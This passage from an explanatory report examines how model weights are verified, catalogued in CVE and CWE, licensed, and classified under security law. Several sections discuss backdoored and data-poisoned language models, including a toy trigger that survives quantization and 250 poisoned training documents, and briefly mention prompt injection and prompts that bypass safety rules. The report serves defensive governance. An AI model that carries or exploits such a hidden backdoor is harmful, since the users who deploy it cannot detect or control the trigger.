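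Liu and Tsai conclude that such files can often be reproduced, but that distributors disclose too little for others to do it reliably. The missing details matter because an honest conversion in a different software environment can produce a different file, so a mismatch doesn't prove tampering. They propose that converters sign a manifest that contains:

- the hash of the original weights
- the quantization settings, including the precision of each array
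- the hash of any file of statistics used to guide the rounding
- the software version and compiler settings
- the tokenizer, chat template and other metadata

Anyone could then repeat the conversion and compare the results. An exact match matters because approximate comparison is unreliable. Liu and Tsai's statistical tests could detect random tampering above a certain level, but not a targeted edit to the weights that represent individual tokens.

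A match would show that the converter was honest, but not that the original was harmless. In the toy example of a backdoor that appears only after rounding, a faithful conversion turns eight small weights into a working trigger. Anyone who repeats the conversion will get the same backdoored file, with the correct hash.

Fine-tuned copies are harder to verify. Repeating the fine-tuning takes far less computation than repeating the original training, but it still requires the data and may give slightly different weights each time. The practical way to link a fine-tuned copy to its original is a signed statement that model B came from model A, listing both hashes, the data and the method. CoSAI calls this signature chaining. Sharif's draft proposal for the Internet Engineering Task Force covers signed records of training data as well as signatures on full-precision and quantized weights.

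Such a chain is only as trustworthy as the people who sign each step, and most models don't have one. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* found that 29.6% of models on Hugging Face are labeled with a base model. The uploader usually supplies this label and doesn't have to prove it's correct. The figure doesn't show how many models are missing a label they should have, because some weren't built from another model.

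### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials lists the components in a product. When someone discovers a flaw in a component, a company can search its lists to find the affected products. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, added a separate category for models in versions 1.5 and 3.0 respectively.

| | CycloneDX | SPDX |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the category | machine-learning-model | AIPackage |
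| Design and training | task, architecture, datasets | type of model, training information, hyperparameters |
| Performance | test metrics | test metrics |
| Known problems | technical limitations, ethical considerations | limitations, safety risk assessment |
| Link to a parent model | "pedigree" field | ancestor and descendant relationships |

CycloneDX already had categories for libraries and firmware when it added separate ones for data and models in the same version. Giving models their own category fits the opaque-artifact view. It is also practical, because a buyer wants to know a model's training data and test results, and a software library has neither.

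The Australian Signals Directorate advises organizations to require a bill of materials for AI systems and to prefer models whose documentation lists training data sources and known limitations. The publisher writes many of these entries, and a format can't make them true or complete. A publisher who doesn't know about the 250 poisoned documents will list the dataset without mentioning them.

A company's records of its models are more useful after someone finds a backdoor. If they contain the hash of each model and its parents, the company can find every product that uses the affected model or one derived from it. Without those records, its engineers would have to work out each model's ancestry from file names and old download logs.

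## What counts as a vulnerability in a model

When a stranger's model file takes over the computer that opens it, whether people see a user's mistake or a vulnerability in the loader depends on whether they consider models programs or data. Those who consider models programs expect users to prevent such attacks, since everyone knows that running a stranger's program is dangerous. Those who consider models data expect the loader's developers to prevent them, because opening a data file shouldn't run anyone's code.

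It can also decide whether the flaw gets a CVE identifier, such as CVE-2025-32434. The CVE Program assigns these identifiers to publicly known security flaws so that everyone calls a flaw by the same name. Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) explain in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* that much of security teams' daily work depends on these identifiers. Scanning software checks the versions of installed programs against a list of CVEs. US regulations tell civilian agencies to patch all "known" vulnerabilities, which people usually take to mean those in a national database that requires a CVE number for every entry.

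### One malicious file under three policies

A model file that declares a false array size can corrupt the loader's memory, as in the GGUF flaws, and the file's author could use this to run code.

TensorFlow's developers treat a model as a program and the pictures it processes as data. They wouldn't count a memory corruption bug triggered by a malicious model as a vulnerability. Under their security policy, memory corruption qualifies only if an attacker can exploit it through "production-grade, benign models", and anyone reporting it has to demonstrate the exploit on a model published by Alphabet, Google's parent company. The same bug would qualify if a malicious PNG picture triggered it in a benign image-recognition model, because PNG is one of eight input formats that the developers consider safe to accept from strangers.

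llama.cpp's developers would probably fix the bug. In January 2026, they approved a proposal by ngxson (2026), a contributor, to "narrow down the scope of what we consider a vulnerability". llama.cpp's revised policy covers only the core library, the ggml tensor library, the Python tools for GGUF files and parts of the server. The GGUF parser belongs to ggml, so it is still covered. But the developers also advise users to run untrusted models in a sandbox, and add that none of the topics in this advice count as vulnerabilities. Taken strictly, that would exclude every malicious model file. They don't seem to apply it so strictly, because they fixed the second GGUF overflow in build b8146, and the policy was already in b8064.

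In Keras, a malicious file would more likely name a dangerous function than a false size, and whether that counts as a vulnerability depends on a setting called safe mode. Safe mode is on by default, and the documentation that Digregorio and colleagues quote warns that turning it off can lead to arbitrary code execution. The documentation also limits safe mode to the newer Keras format, so a flaw involving older HDF5 files fell outside its documented protection. Google's security team declined to treat that flaw as a bug, but Keras's developers fixed it anyway, and it still received a CVE.

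| Software | How the attacker runs code | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow | a malicious model | the user, by using a sandbox |
| TensorFlow | a malicious PNG given to an honest model | the developers |
| llama.cpp | a GGUF file that corrupts memory in the parser | the developers |
| Keras, safe mode on | a file that gets around safe mode | the developers |
| Keras, safe mode off | a Lambda layer | the user |

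TensorFlow's rule is reasonable for SavedModels. A malicious SavedModel can already read and write files with ordinary graph operations, so fixing a memory error would do little to limit an attacker. A GGUF file has no such operations, so a parser bug gives an attacker capabilities the format was supposed to rule out.

These policies also make the number of CVEs a poor guide to safety. Digregorio and colleagues found remarkably few earlier CVEs for loaders advertised as secure, and their own were the first official ones for Keras's safe mode. A project that promises nothing about untrusted files will have even fewer, even if those files can easily take over a computer.

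### Cyera's dispute with llama.cpp

Researchers and developers sometimes can't agree on whether a flaw needs fixing. Tokarev and Itach (2026), in *Breaking Local AI Runtimes*, describe ten flaws they found in llama.cpp while working for the security company Cyera. They reported the first in July 2025. That October they asked MITRE, a US nonprofit that issues CVE numbers when no other organization will, to assign them. The maintainers closed several reports without a fix, and MITRE never assigned a number.

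The researchers then turned to VulnCheck, another organization that can issue CVEs. It reserved ten CVE numbers on May 7, 2026. On June 1, five of the ten flaws were still unpatched, and the researchers published their own patches.

This account comes from the researchers and includes little of the maintainers' reasoning. Some reports concerned a sample Android app. The maintainers had replaced its code a few weeks earlier, and their current policy doesn't cover the app. Other reports concerned the server, which the policy advises against using on untrusted networks. The maintainers approved the narrower policy four days after closing the Android reports, but the dates alone don't show that one led to the other.

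A lack of time may also explain some of the refusals. llama.cpp's maintainers are volunteers who ask for at least 90 days to fix a flaw, require a working demonstration and reject reports written entirely by AI. At a CVE Program forum in July 2026, participants described open-source maintainers struggling with large numbers of AI-assisted reports. Daniel Larson, of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, said last-resort issuers were under growing pressure too.

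The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), which took effect after the dispute, give the issuer whose scope fits best, often the product's own developer, the first chance to assign a CVE number. If a flaw is already public and that issuer refuses or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a higher-level organization in the program decides. A developer therefore can't keep a flaw out of the catalog just by calling it out of scope. But giving a flaw a CVE number doesn't oblige anyone to patch it, as the five unpatched flaws show.

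### Backdoors under the CVE rules

The flaws in llama.cpp were ordinary programming errors. It is less clear what the CVE Program should do when the loader works correctly and the problem is in the function the model learned.

The program's definition of a vulnerability is a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. It also includes behavior that "allows the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". Neither part requires the weakness to be in code. Issuers must not refuse a number solely because a product uses AI.

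However, the rules treat backdoors differently depending on how they got there:

- An attacker replaces an honest publisher's weights with a backdoored copy. Issuers may treat a product that someone has modified to become malicious as a vulnerability.
- A stranger publishes a backdoored model as their own. This looks more like general-purpose malicious code, which issuers must not treat as a vulnerability.
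- An honest publisher trains on text that contains 250 poisoned documents. Neither rule fits well, because nobody altered the finished model and the publisher meant no harm. The general definition still applies if the trigger makes the model leak customer records, for example.

An issuer who can't reach a clear decision should assign a number, so the third case would probably get one.

The CVE program has been slow to develop guidance on AI. At a CVE Board meeting in December 2024, a member warned that outside organizations might set the scope for AI if the program didn't. The program published an article on AI-related CVEs in February 2025, and by October its AI working group had drafted a playbook. According to the CVE Board (2025), the playbook focuses on problems such as unsafe model loading and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads. The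 working group stressed that most problems arise in applications that use models rather than in the models themselves.

A separate catalog, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), lists general types of mistake instead of flaws in particular products. CWE's *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology* has four entries. Three concern how software handles a model's prompts, outputs and settings. The fourth, CWE-1039, covers systems that fail to handle inputs altered to cause a wrong classification. It dates from 2018 and now also covers chatbots and prompts that get around their safety rules. A backdoor's trigger could fit this description, but no entry names backdoors in weights.

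CWE's editors think the distinction between instructions and data matters less than many people in AI believe, because CWE classifies most weaknesses by insecure behavior, whether it comes from code, configuration or data. Under this approach, weights can contain a weakness without being code.

### Earlier cases

In March 2020, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University published a vulnerability note about nearly all neural networks. CERT/CC warned that an attacker who can influence the input to a classifier trained by gradient descent can make it give a wrong answer. In one example, stickers on a road made a Tesla change lanes. CERT/CC called the weakness a vulnerability in the algorithm and knew of no specific practical solution. The note has no CVE number, and CERT/CC notified no vendors because the problem belonged to no particular product.

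Spring and colleagues, some of whom had written the note, then asked whether it should have had a CVE number. They read the rules of the time as supporting one, but several CERT/CC analysts thought the problem belonged in a catalog of general weaknesses, because nobody owns gradient descent or could fix it. The note also got an odd severity score, the maximum of 10.0, because the standard scale is based on the worst reasonable outcome and an algorithm can end up in a car.

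CVEs for particular products have been easier to assign:

| CVE | Product | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2019-20634 | Proofpoint's email filter | attackers could copy the model and use the copy to design emails that score well |
| CVE-2019-8760 | Apple's Face ID | a flaw that Apple fixed by "improving Face ID machine learning models" |
| CVE-2025-26644 | Microsoft's Windows Hello | altered input could fool the system that recognizes a user |

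According to the CVE Program's *CVE-2019-20634*, the email filter's scores appeared in message headers, where attackers could collect them to train a copy of the filter. Hiding the scores would presumably have made this harder without changing the model. The Windows Hello flaw, which OffSeq's *CVE-2025-26644* files under CWE-1039, was also in a recognition system within a larger product.

Face ID is the closest precedent for patching weights, though Spring and colleagues note that Apple released no details. In each of the three cases, one company controlled the product and could send an update to its users. None involved a weight file that other people download, alter and republish.

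### Why weights are hard to patch

The backdoored 88-byte file is easy to repair. Changing w from 2 to 0 removes the backdoor, and testing all eight inputs proves it. Ordinary software is harder to repair, but developers follow the same pattern. They change the faulty lines, test the result and release a new version. They can then warn users in an advisory that every version before b8146 is affected.

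The publisher of a large model usually doesn't know which weights to change to remove a backdoor, so it has to train the model further or start again with cleaner data. Further training can change every weight and affect unrelated abilities, so the publisher has to repeat all its tests, which still can't prove that the backdoor is gone. CERT/CC similarly cautions that training classifiers on altered inputs makes attacks much harder but doesn't guarantee that they will fail.

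Changing something other than the weights is often easier. Spring and colleagues discuss a T-shirt whose printed pattern hid the wearer from two systems that detect people in images. They suggest requiring people to wear a uniform, or switching to infrared cameras, since a heat pattern is harder to make than a printed one.

It is also hard to specify which copies of a model a vulnerability affects. A company can replace the weights for everyone at once if it runs the model on its own servers, but it can't recall weights it has published, and people will have fine-tuned and quantized some of the copies. If a model with many derivatives, such as IBM's Granite 3.1, turned out to have a backdoor, fine-tuning might have removed it from some derivatives and left it in others. No range of version numbers could separate the two groups, because independent publishers choose their own names and numbers.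 A list of hashes would identify exact copies but miss every derivative.

Someone would have to test each derivative of a backdoored model with the trigger. Publishing the trigger would let owners do this, but it would also show attackers how to use the backdoor in every unfixed copy. Software advisories involve a similar risk, but they usually come with a patch.

The CVE rules don't settle how many CVE numbers to assign when a model's derivatives inherit its backdoor. Products that share "vulnerable code" must share one number, while other products should get different ones. If weights count as code, one number could cover the original model and every derivative that kept the backdoor. Otherwise, each derivative might need its own, which would be unmanageable for a popular model.

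### Whether models should get CVEs

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues against assigning CVEs to AI models. The company proposes asking whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that breaks a security guarantee, and whether the problem is specific enough to that model that a CVE would help users fix it. For most attacks, NVIDIA answers no to both. Attackers can trick any model with altered inputs, or copy it by querying it enough times, so a CVE would only repeat what is already known.

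NVIDIA compares this to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. The database works as designed, and the fault is in the application that passed the commands along. NVIDIA has some interest in the outcome, since it publishes models and would have to deal with CVEs for them. But it also makes software for running models, so it would still be responsible for many flaws under its own argument.

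The comparison works well for altered inputs but poorly for backdoors. A web developer can keep database commands out of a query because they know what those commands look like, but a developer building on a backdoored model can't filter out a trigger they don't know. NVIDIA itself makes an exception for deliberately poisoned weights, which it calls a "discrete, trackable artifact" that may deserve a CVE, though it thinks checking the model's origin would often work better.

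Spring and colleagues also object that every trained model they knew of was vulnerable to an attacker who understood its defenses, so every published model could carry an open CVE. They add that researchers might stop sharing models if they saw a CVE as a mark against their work. But a trained model has a definite version and can stay in use for years, so it is easier to track than an algorithm.

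Companies already accept reports about many of the problems that NVIDIA would leave out of the CVE system. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of AI vendors' disclosure policies, found that when policies mentioned data poisoning, model copying or similar attacks, they accepted reports of them more than 80% of the time. This is consistent with NVIDIA's position, because a company can fix its own product without publishing a CVE. The figure doesn't show how often companies fix the problems people report, and one travel company, Skyscanner, described some problems as "acceptable behavior from LLM models".

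The best case for a CVE is a particular weight file with a reproducible backdoor. It passes both of NVIDIA's tests, and under the CVE rules, issuers are supposed to assign numbers whether or not a fix exists. A company could look up the number, find the file in its records and stop using it. General susceptibility to altered inputs fits better in CWE, where it already has an entry.

### Reporting flaws that aren't vulnerabilities

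Some researchers would rather build a reporting system for AI than expand the CVE system to cover it. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which extends a 2025 proposal by Longpre and others, defines a flaw as any condition or behavior that lets an AI system violate a policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects. The definition covers backdoors as well as dangerous medical advice that a chatbot gives without any attacker, and applying it doesn't require deciding first whether the weights are code.

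Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts. Only three of the systems let people report anonymously, and eight shared reports with other organizations. The forms ranged from seven fields to 53. To identify the model, most had a field only for its name, although developers said they also need the version and how the person accessed it. The fix could differ, for example, between Claude on Anthropic's website and Claude inside another company's product. For a downloaded model, the equivalent details would include the file's hash, its quantization and the chat template.

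The FLARE-AI reporting system has six required fields and can send one report to several developers, security coordinators and public databases. This would help most with flaws that affect many companies' models, which researchers now have to report to each company separately. FLARE-AI's partners include CERT/CC, MITRE and Hugging Face.

Separate databases have had trouble matching the reach of the CVE system. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) counts 40 public entries in the AI Vulnerability Database, all from 2022 and 2023, whereas the CVE list had about 140,000 by August 2020. FLARE-AI might do better because it feeds existing databases instead of competing with them. But a report only helps if someone can and will act on it, and many people who upload altered copies of a model have no security contact and don't plan to maintain the copies.

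## Licensing weights as software or as data

A license can determine who may test a model, change its weights and share the result. For example, if a publisher doesn't maintain a backdoored model, someone else could publish a repaired copy, provided the license allows it. But a license only permits what an owner could otherwise forbid, and it isn't clear that publishers own any rights in their weights.

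### Whether anyone owns the numbers

Copyright protects human expression, and it covers computer programs because programmers make creative choices when they write them. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) argues that US copyright probably doesn't cover weights. Developers choose the data and the training method, but the training algorithm sets the individual numbers. For a similar reason, the US Copyright Office has refused to register images generated from prompts. Weights are also functional, and copyright doesn't extend to a procedure or method of operation.

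Compiled programs are the best counterexample to the argument that weights can't be copyrighted because they are functional and practically unreadable. The ones and zeros in an executable are both, yet copying them infringes copyright. Henderson and Lemley reply that a compiler derives them from source code that a person wrote, whereas nobody wrote a trained model. By this reasoning, a model that Tracr compiles from a RASP program might qualify for protection because a person wrote the program, even though the file looks like any other set of weights.

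A publisher could also claim that the weights are a compilation of the model's training data. Henderson and Lemley doubt this too, since most publishers collected that data automatically from websites they don't own. Publishers also have reason not to argue this in court, because authors are suing them for putting copies of their work into models. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) agrees that weights are unlikely to qualify for copyright but notes that there is no settled precedent.

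European lawyers have similar doubts. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026) calls copyright in weights doubtful and points out that the EU's highest court has never recognized it. However, the EU has a database right, which rewards investment instead of creativity. For 15 years, the maker of a database can stop others from extracting or reusing a substantial part of it.

Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* argues that weights could qualify as a protected database, because they are a collection of numbers that people can look up individually and that cost a great deal to produce. One difficulty is that items in a database must keep their value when separated, but the four-billionth parameter of Qwen2.5-7B means nothing by itself. Another is that the investment must go into obtaining, checking or presenting existing material, and in a case about horse-racing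 data, the court excluded the cost of creating the material.

Training seems to create weights. The article suggests that the numbers already existed and training only collects and organizes them, but the same could be said of writing any timetable. The right also covers only makers based in the EU, so the French company Mistral might have a right that Alibaba lacks.

The law firm Dreyfus (2026) rejects both copyright and the database right for trained models and considers trade secret law the best protection. This helps companies that keep their weights private. But information generally stops being a trade secret once its owner publishes it, so the publisher of an open-weight model can't rely on this protection.

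### Rulings from Beijing, London and Munich

The most direct ruling on a developer's rights in its weights comes from China. In June 2020, Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, launched an effect that turned users' faces into cartoon characters, using a model it had trained on artists' drawings. Seven weeks later, an app called B612 launched a similar effect. The Beijing Intellectual Property Court found that the two apps' models had nearly identical architecture and layer data, and that B612's operator, Yiruike, had no adequate evidence that it had developed its own.

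In March 2025, the court ruled that Yiruike had competed unfairly by using the architecture and parameters of Douyin's model. According to China IP Law Update's *Artificial Intelligence Models Can Be Protected with the Anti-Unfair Competition Law*, the court protected the model under competition law, not copyright law. China's Supreme People's Court later included the case in a list meant to guide other courts. The ruling depended on Yiruike exploiting Douyin's investment in the model to compete for the same users. A security company that gives away a repaired model would presumably have a better defense, though the case didn't test this.

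In November 2025, two European courts considered whether weights contain copies of the works used to train them. In London, the photo agency Getty Images had sued Stability AI over the image generator Stable Diffusion. According to *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others* (Wilkins, 2025), the judge accepted that an intangible model could be an "article" under copyright law, as software can. But the judge held that the weights weren't an infringing copy because they stored no copies of Getty's pictures. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) reports that a Munich court held a week later that OpenAI's models did contain nine song lyrics, because simple prompts could retrieve them.

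The rulings don't necessarily conflict, since the Munich court had evidence about particular lyrics. Neither ruling has settled the matter. The Munich ruling came from a first-instance court and wasn't yet final when Meese described it, and Getty took its case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026. According to Tobitt (2025), the judge who gave permission for the appeal said the question could have far-reaching effects on AI models and on software generally.

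If the Munich court is right, anyone who shares a repaired model may also be sharing copies of songs. The model publisher's license can't permit this, because the publisher doesn't own the songs.

### Software, data and use-restricted licenses

Most publishers license their weights without waiting for the courts to rule. Many use software licenses such as MIT and Apache 2.0, and so treat the weights as another part of a program. These licenses let anyone use, change and share the work, even commercially. Alibaba releases most of its Qwen models under Apache 2.0.

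LF AI & Data, a branch of the Linux Foundation, instead recommends open data licenses for weights, and groups them with datasets and test results. One of its examples is CC-BY-4.0, a Creative Commons license that mainly requires people to credit the source. This license explicitly covers the EU database right but grants no patent rights, whereas Apache 2.0 grants patent rights and doesn't mention databases.

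Use-restricted licenses rely less on assumptions about whether weights are code or data, and treat a model as a tool that some people will misuse. The OpenRAIL license for Stable Diffusion, for example, forbids using it "to provide medical advice and medical results interpretation". The Free Software Foundation, which campaigns for users' right to study and change software, calls such licenses nonfree and unethical, according to Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses*.

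These restrictions may also be hard to enforce. In late 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court over responsible-use terms, although people had openly used Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of others without their consent. If no copyright or related right covers the weights, the conditions in most open licenses never take effect, as Wolters Kluwer's *The Jungle Bird, El Diablo, and the Zombie* points out. The model's publisher could still sue for breach of contract, but a contract binds only people who agreed to it, and someone who got the model from a third party may not have.

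OpenMDW, which the Linux Foundation developed with companies including Amazon, Meta, IBM and Microsoft, tries to avoid the choice between software and data. It comes closer than the other licenses to treating a model as a distinct kind of artifact. The license covers "Model Materials", meaning the architecture, the parameters and any accompanying data, documentation and software. It grants permission under all copyright, patent, database and trade secret rights in the package, so it works the same way whichever of those rights turn out to exist.

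In August 2026, Dolan of the Linux Foundation submitted version 1.1 of the license to the Open Source Initiative (OSI), which approves open-source licenses. NVIDIA had already adopted it for 19 models. In *For Approval* (2026), Dolan argues that existing licenses may not explicitly grant rights in weights and data. For most users, the license probably differs little in practice from MIT, because a publisher who releases weights under MIT clearly means to let people use them.

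### What the source code of a model would be

The GNU General Public License (GPL) requires anyone who distributes a program to provide its source code, defined as the "preferred form of the work for making modifications" (quoted in All Things Open). For a Tracr model, that form is the RASP program. For the 88-byte file, it is arguably the numbers themselves, since editing b is the easiest way to turn AND into OR.

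Large trained models are harder to classify. People usually modify one by fine-tuning its weights, as the makers of Granite 3.1's 146 derivatives did. Even a publisher that has all the training data would rarely repeat years of chip time to make a small change. This suggests that the weights are the preferred form for modification.

However, being able to modify weights directly doesn't show that they are the source, since people also patch executables without having the source code. Fine-tuning may suppress a backdoor without revealing where it came from. An engineer needs the training data and code to find 250 poisoned documents and train a new model without them. The preferred form for modification therefore seems to depend on the change being made. Weights are best for adding a skill, but the data and code are better for finding and removing something the model should not have learned.

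The Open Source Initiative's (OSI) Open Source AI Definition, published in October 2024, requires the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and information about the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system". OSI's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* says that training data is not equivalent to source code. OSI allows developers to withhold some data because, for example, privacy law may prevent a hospital from sharing patients' records. OSI takes no position on whether copyright covers parameters and asks for free "terms" instead of a "license".

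The answers are slightly more demanding than the Open Source Initiative's definition. They list all legally shareable training data as part of the preferred form, while the definition requires only a description of all the data and a list of where to get whatever is available. The difference matters for security because nobody can find a trigger in the data by searching a description of it. Developers rarely meet even the definition's standard. TechTarget's *A legal minefield* reports that a May 2026 survey of 40 models that weren't fully closed found none that qualified as open-source AI.

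Many free-software advocates thought OSI had asked for too little. Kühn (2024) argued in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of “Open Source”* that OSI's definition weakened the term. A reader on the Linux news site LWN quoted Tom Callaway's criticism that the definition had "a loophole that makes data optional". The FSF wants users to be able to retrain a model from scratch as well as fine-tune it, according to slides by Kooyman. It would call a medical model nonfree if the model came without its training data, but FOSS Force (2025) reports that the FSF might consider using such a model ethically excusable.

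The label "open source" also has legal consequences, since some EU laws exempt open-source products from certain duties.

### Debian's unfinished debate

Debian's developers voted in 2022 to ship firmware without source code, but they haven't settled the same question for models. In April 2025, Mo Zhou proposed that a model released without its original training data or program should fail Debian's free software guidelines, even if its license is free. Eight developers seconded the proposal, which would keep such models out of "main", the part of the archive reserved for free software. Its appendix notes that some of these models might still meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI.

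Debian's rules would apply to weights even if they were classed as data. A participant in the discussion *Non-LLM example where we do not in practice use original training data* (2025) explained that Debian applies its standard to everything it distributes, whereas many other free-software distributions apply theirs only to executable code. Those distributions might accept a model without its training data if they class its weights as data. *Explain why freedom matters here*, a comment on Debian's unofficial machine learning policy, gives a reason for the stricter approach. A model that moderates website comments determines which comments appear, even though it may look like data.

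Zhou withdrew the proposal in May 2025, writing in *withdrawing Proposal A* (2025) that the community was "underprepared to vote on this". Hartman (2025), in *Withdrawing my option*, also dropped an alternative that hadn't attracted enough seconds. Thorsten Glaser's counter-proposal was more hostile to AI but possibly more flexible about storage. According to a reader's comment on LWN, it would have allowed some free models into Debian's secondary "contrib" section if Debian could distribute their training data in its "non-free" section. Glaser resubmitted it in February 2026, during a new debate over AI. Debian's 2026 resolution on language models concerned whether contributors may use them, which is a separate question.

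### Publishing a corrected copy

A company might discover that a certain phrase makes an open-weight language model give false answers. It fine-tunes the model until the phrase no longer has this effect, and wants to publish the result. What it has to do depends on the license:

| License | May it publish the corrected weights? | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 | yes | include the license, keep notices, mark changed files |
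| CC-BY-4.0 | yes | credit the original and say that the copy is modified |
| OpenRAIL | yes | pass on the use restrictions |
| Meta's Llama 3 license | yes | pass on Meta's terms, start the new name with "Llama 3" |
| OpenMDW-1.1 | yes | include the license, keep notices |
| GPL | unclear | provide the source code, whatever that is |

The GPL could prevent a company from distributing a corrected copy of a model's weights, because it requires distributors to provide the source code. A company that has only the weights can't comply if the training data counts as the source code, so only the original publisher could distribute the correction. If the weights count as the source code, the company can comply by publishing the corrected weights.

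The other licenses allow the repair but can complicate related work. Some OpenRAIL terms depend on intent, such as a ban on spreading false information "with the purpose of harming others", so they pose little risk to a tester. The ban on medical advice has no such limit. Someone who asks a model medical questions to look for a trigger isn't really advising a patient, but might still want a lawyer's opinion first. Henderson and Lemley warn that broad terms discourage good-faith research. While researchers were testing whether its model copied protected works, Midjourney, an image-generation company, threatened to collect money from users whose infringement of others' rights cost it money. It removed the threat after the researchers objected.

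Meta's naming rule could help security teams see what a model was derived from. OpenMDW doesn't require people to say what they changed, but the company should still explain the repair and sign the new files. OpenMDW also disclaims liability for hidden defects "whether or not discoverable", so the company would probably find it hard to recover the cost of the repair from the publisher.

If the license forbids modified copies, the code-or-data question matters more. If weights count as a program, the EU's Software Directive would let the company, as a lawful user, observe, study and test them, subject to conditions, but not publish a modified copy. If the database right applies, an EU-based publisher could probably block a fine-tuned copy that still uses a substantial part of the original weights. If no right applies, the company needs no license, although a contract it accepted when downloading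 the model might still bind it.

The company could reduce this risk by publishing only its changes, as a small set of add-on weights. Users would apply these to copies of the original model they already have, so the company wouldn't have to redistribute it.

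## How security frameworks and product laws classify weights

Although publishers choose the license for their weights, they can't choose which laws apply. Legal duties depend on categories such as "software", "product", "AI model" and "technology", and a weight file can fit one category but not another. Security agencies also issue non-binding advice, which can influence what customers ask of their suppliers.

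### "Untrusted third-party code"

*Guidelines for secure AI system development* contains the most direct official statement that weights are code. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published the guidelines in November 2023 with its US counterpart and agencies from 16 other countries. The guidelines advise companies to scan and isolate third-party models and "serialised weights", which "should be treated as untrusted third-party code".

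The agencies give this advice because such files could let an attacker run code remotely. That is a loader exploit, so the advice fits pickle files well. But safetensors files also contain serialized weights, and the agencies make no exception for them. A company that scanned the backdoored 88-byte file and opened it in a sandbox would have followed this advice and would still have the backdoor. The agencies also tell developers to restrict the actions an AI component can trigger, such as editing files, which does more against backdoors.

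The Australian Signals Directorate makes finer distinctions in its guidance, last updated on March 5, 2026. NCSC and the US National Security Agency, which had both backed the 2023 wording, also endorsed this guidance. In it, the agencies describe a model as "the structure that transforms inputs into outputs", without calling weights code, and list four risks to it. An evasion attack uses unusual inputs designed to fool an unaltered model. The other three risks, serialization attacks, model poisoning and hidden malware, all involve tampering with the model or its package. The last two columns of the table compare these three with two of the recommended controls, in light of the experiments described earlier.

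| Risk | Where the attack sits | Does a passive format stop it? | Does performance testing reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serialization attack | code added to the model package | yes, in the weight file, but not in accompanying scripts | no |
| Model poisoning | the learned function | no | only if a test happens to include the trigger |
| Hidden malware | the weights or metadata | no, but another program has to extract it | no, the model works as expected |

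The agencies recommend passive formats and restricted loading modes, and write that these methods "rarely have significant downsides". This is true of safetensors but understates the downsides of PyTorch's restricted mode, which also blocks some harmless models.

In 2025 the UK government published a voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, separate from its code for software. It justified the separate code by saying that "AI has distinct differences to software". The code groups weights with training data as material that may be confidential and need protection. Under the code, developers must publish hashes of the model components they share. They must also record where and when they obtained public training data, so they can check whether a reported poisoning attack reached it. This record would help a publisher look for 250 poisoned documents only after someone had reported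 them. ETSI, a European standards body, has since published EN 304 223, a standard based on the code.

NIST, the US standards institute, already advised developers to protect code from tampering in its guide to secure software development. In 2024 it published SP 800-218A, a supplement for generative AI that adds training data and model weights to that practice as separate items. NIST therefore recommends the same kind of protection for weights as for code, without classifying weights as code.

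Security guidance can list recommended controls without classifying weights as code or data. Lawmakers have more trouble avoiding the question, because a company needs to know whether a law applies to it.

### "Computer code" in EU law

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for hardware and software that companies supply in the EU. Most of its duties apply from December 11, 2027. Manufacturers will have to assess risks, fix vulnerabilities throughout a support period and put the CE mark on products that comply. According to the law firm CMS, fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

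The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers "products with digital elements", including standalone software. The European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025) quotes the legal definition of software as "the part of an electronic information system which consists of computer code". In a March 2026 draft of its *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)*, the Commission explained that computer code generally means either machine code, "the set of instructions directly executed by a computer's processor", or source code, which consists of instructions and statements in a programming language.

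Weights fit neither description, because a processor multiplies by them but doesn't execute them, and nobody wrote them in a programming language. On a literal reading, a file that holds only tensors therefore isn't software. A model release can still contain software, because a bundled Python file is source code and a chat template probably is too.

The literal reading, which excludes weights, seems stronger for a bare file, partly because the act's preamble refers to "software and data" as two things that people share openly. People who want the act to cover weights can argue that lawmakers wanted secure products, and that leaving out the part that determines a product's behavior would serve that purpose badly. The word "generally" in the Commission's explanation also leaves some room for their view. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the matter.

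The Commission finished its guidance in July 2026. The final version isn't binding either, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*. An unofficial guide, cyberresilienceact.eu's *European Commission guidance on the CRA*, reports that the final text also counts both machine code and source code as software.

The EU has not yet officially explained how the act fits with the AI Act, its main law on artificial intelligence. The January 2026 version of the FAQs has sections on nine areas of EU law, from aviation to health data, but none on the AI Act. Minutes of the European Commission's *5th Meeting of the Expert Group on Cybersecurity of Products* (2026), held in June, show that officials were preparing separate guidance on security requirements, conformity assessment and incident reporting under the two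 laws, and tentatively aimed to adopt it by the end of 2026.

### The 24-hour reporting duty

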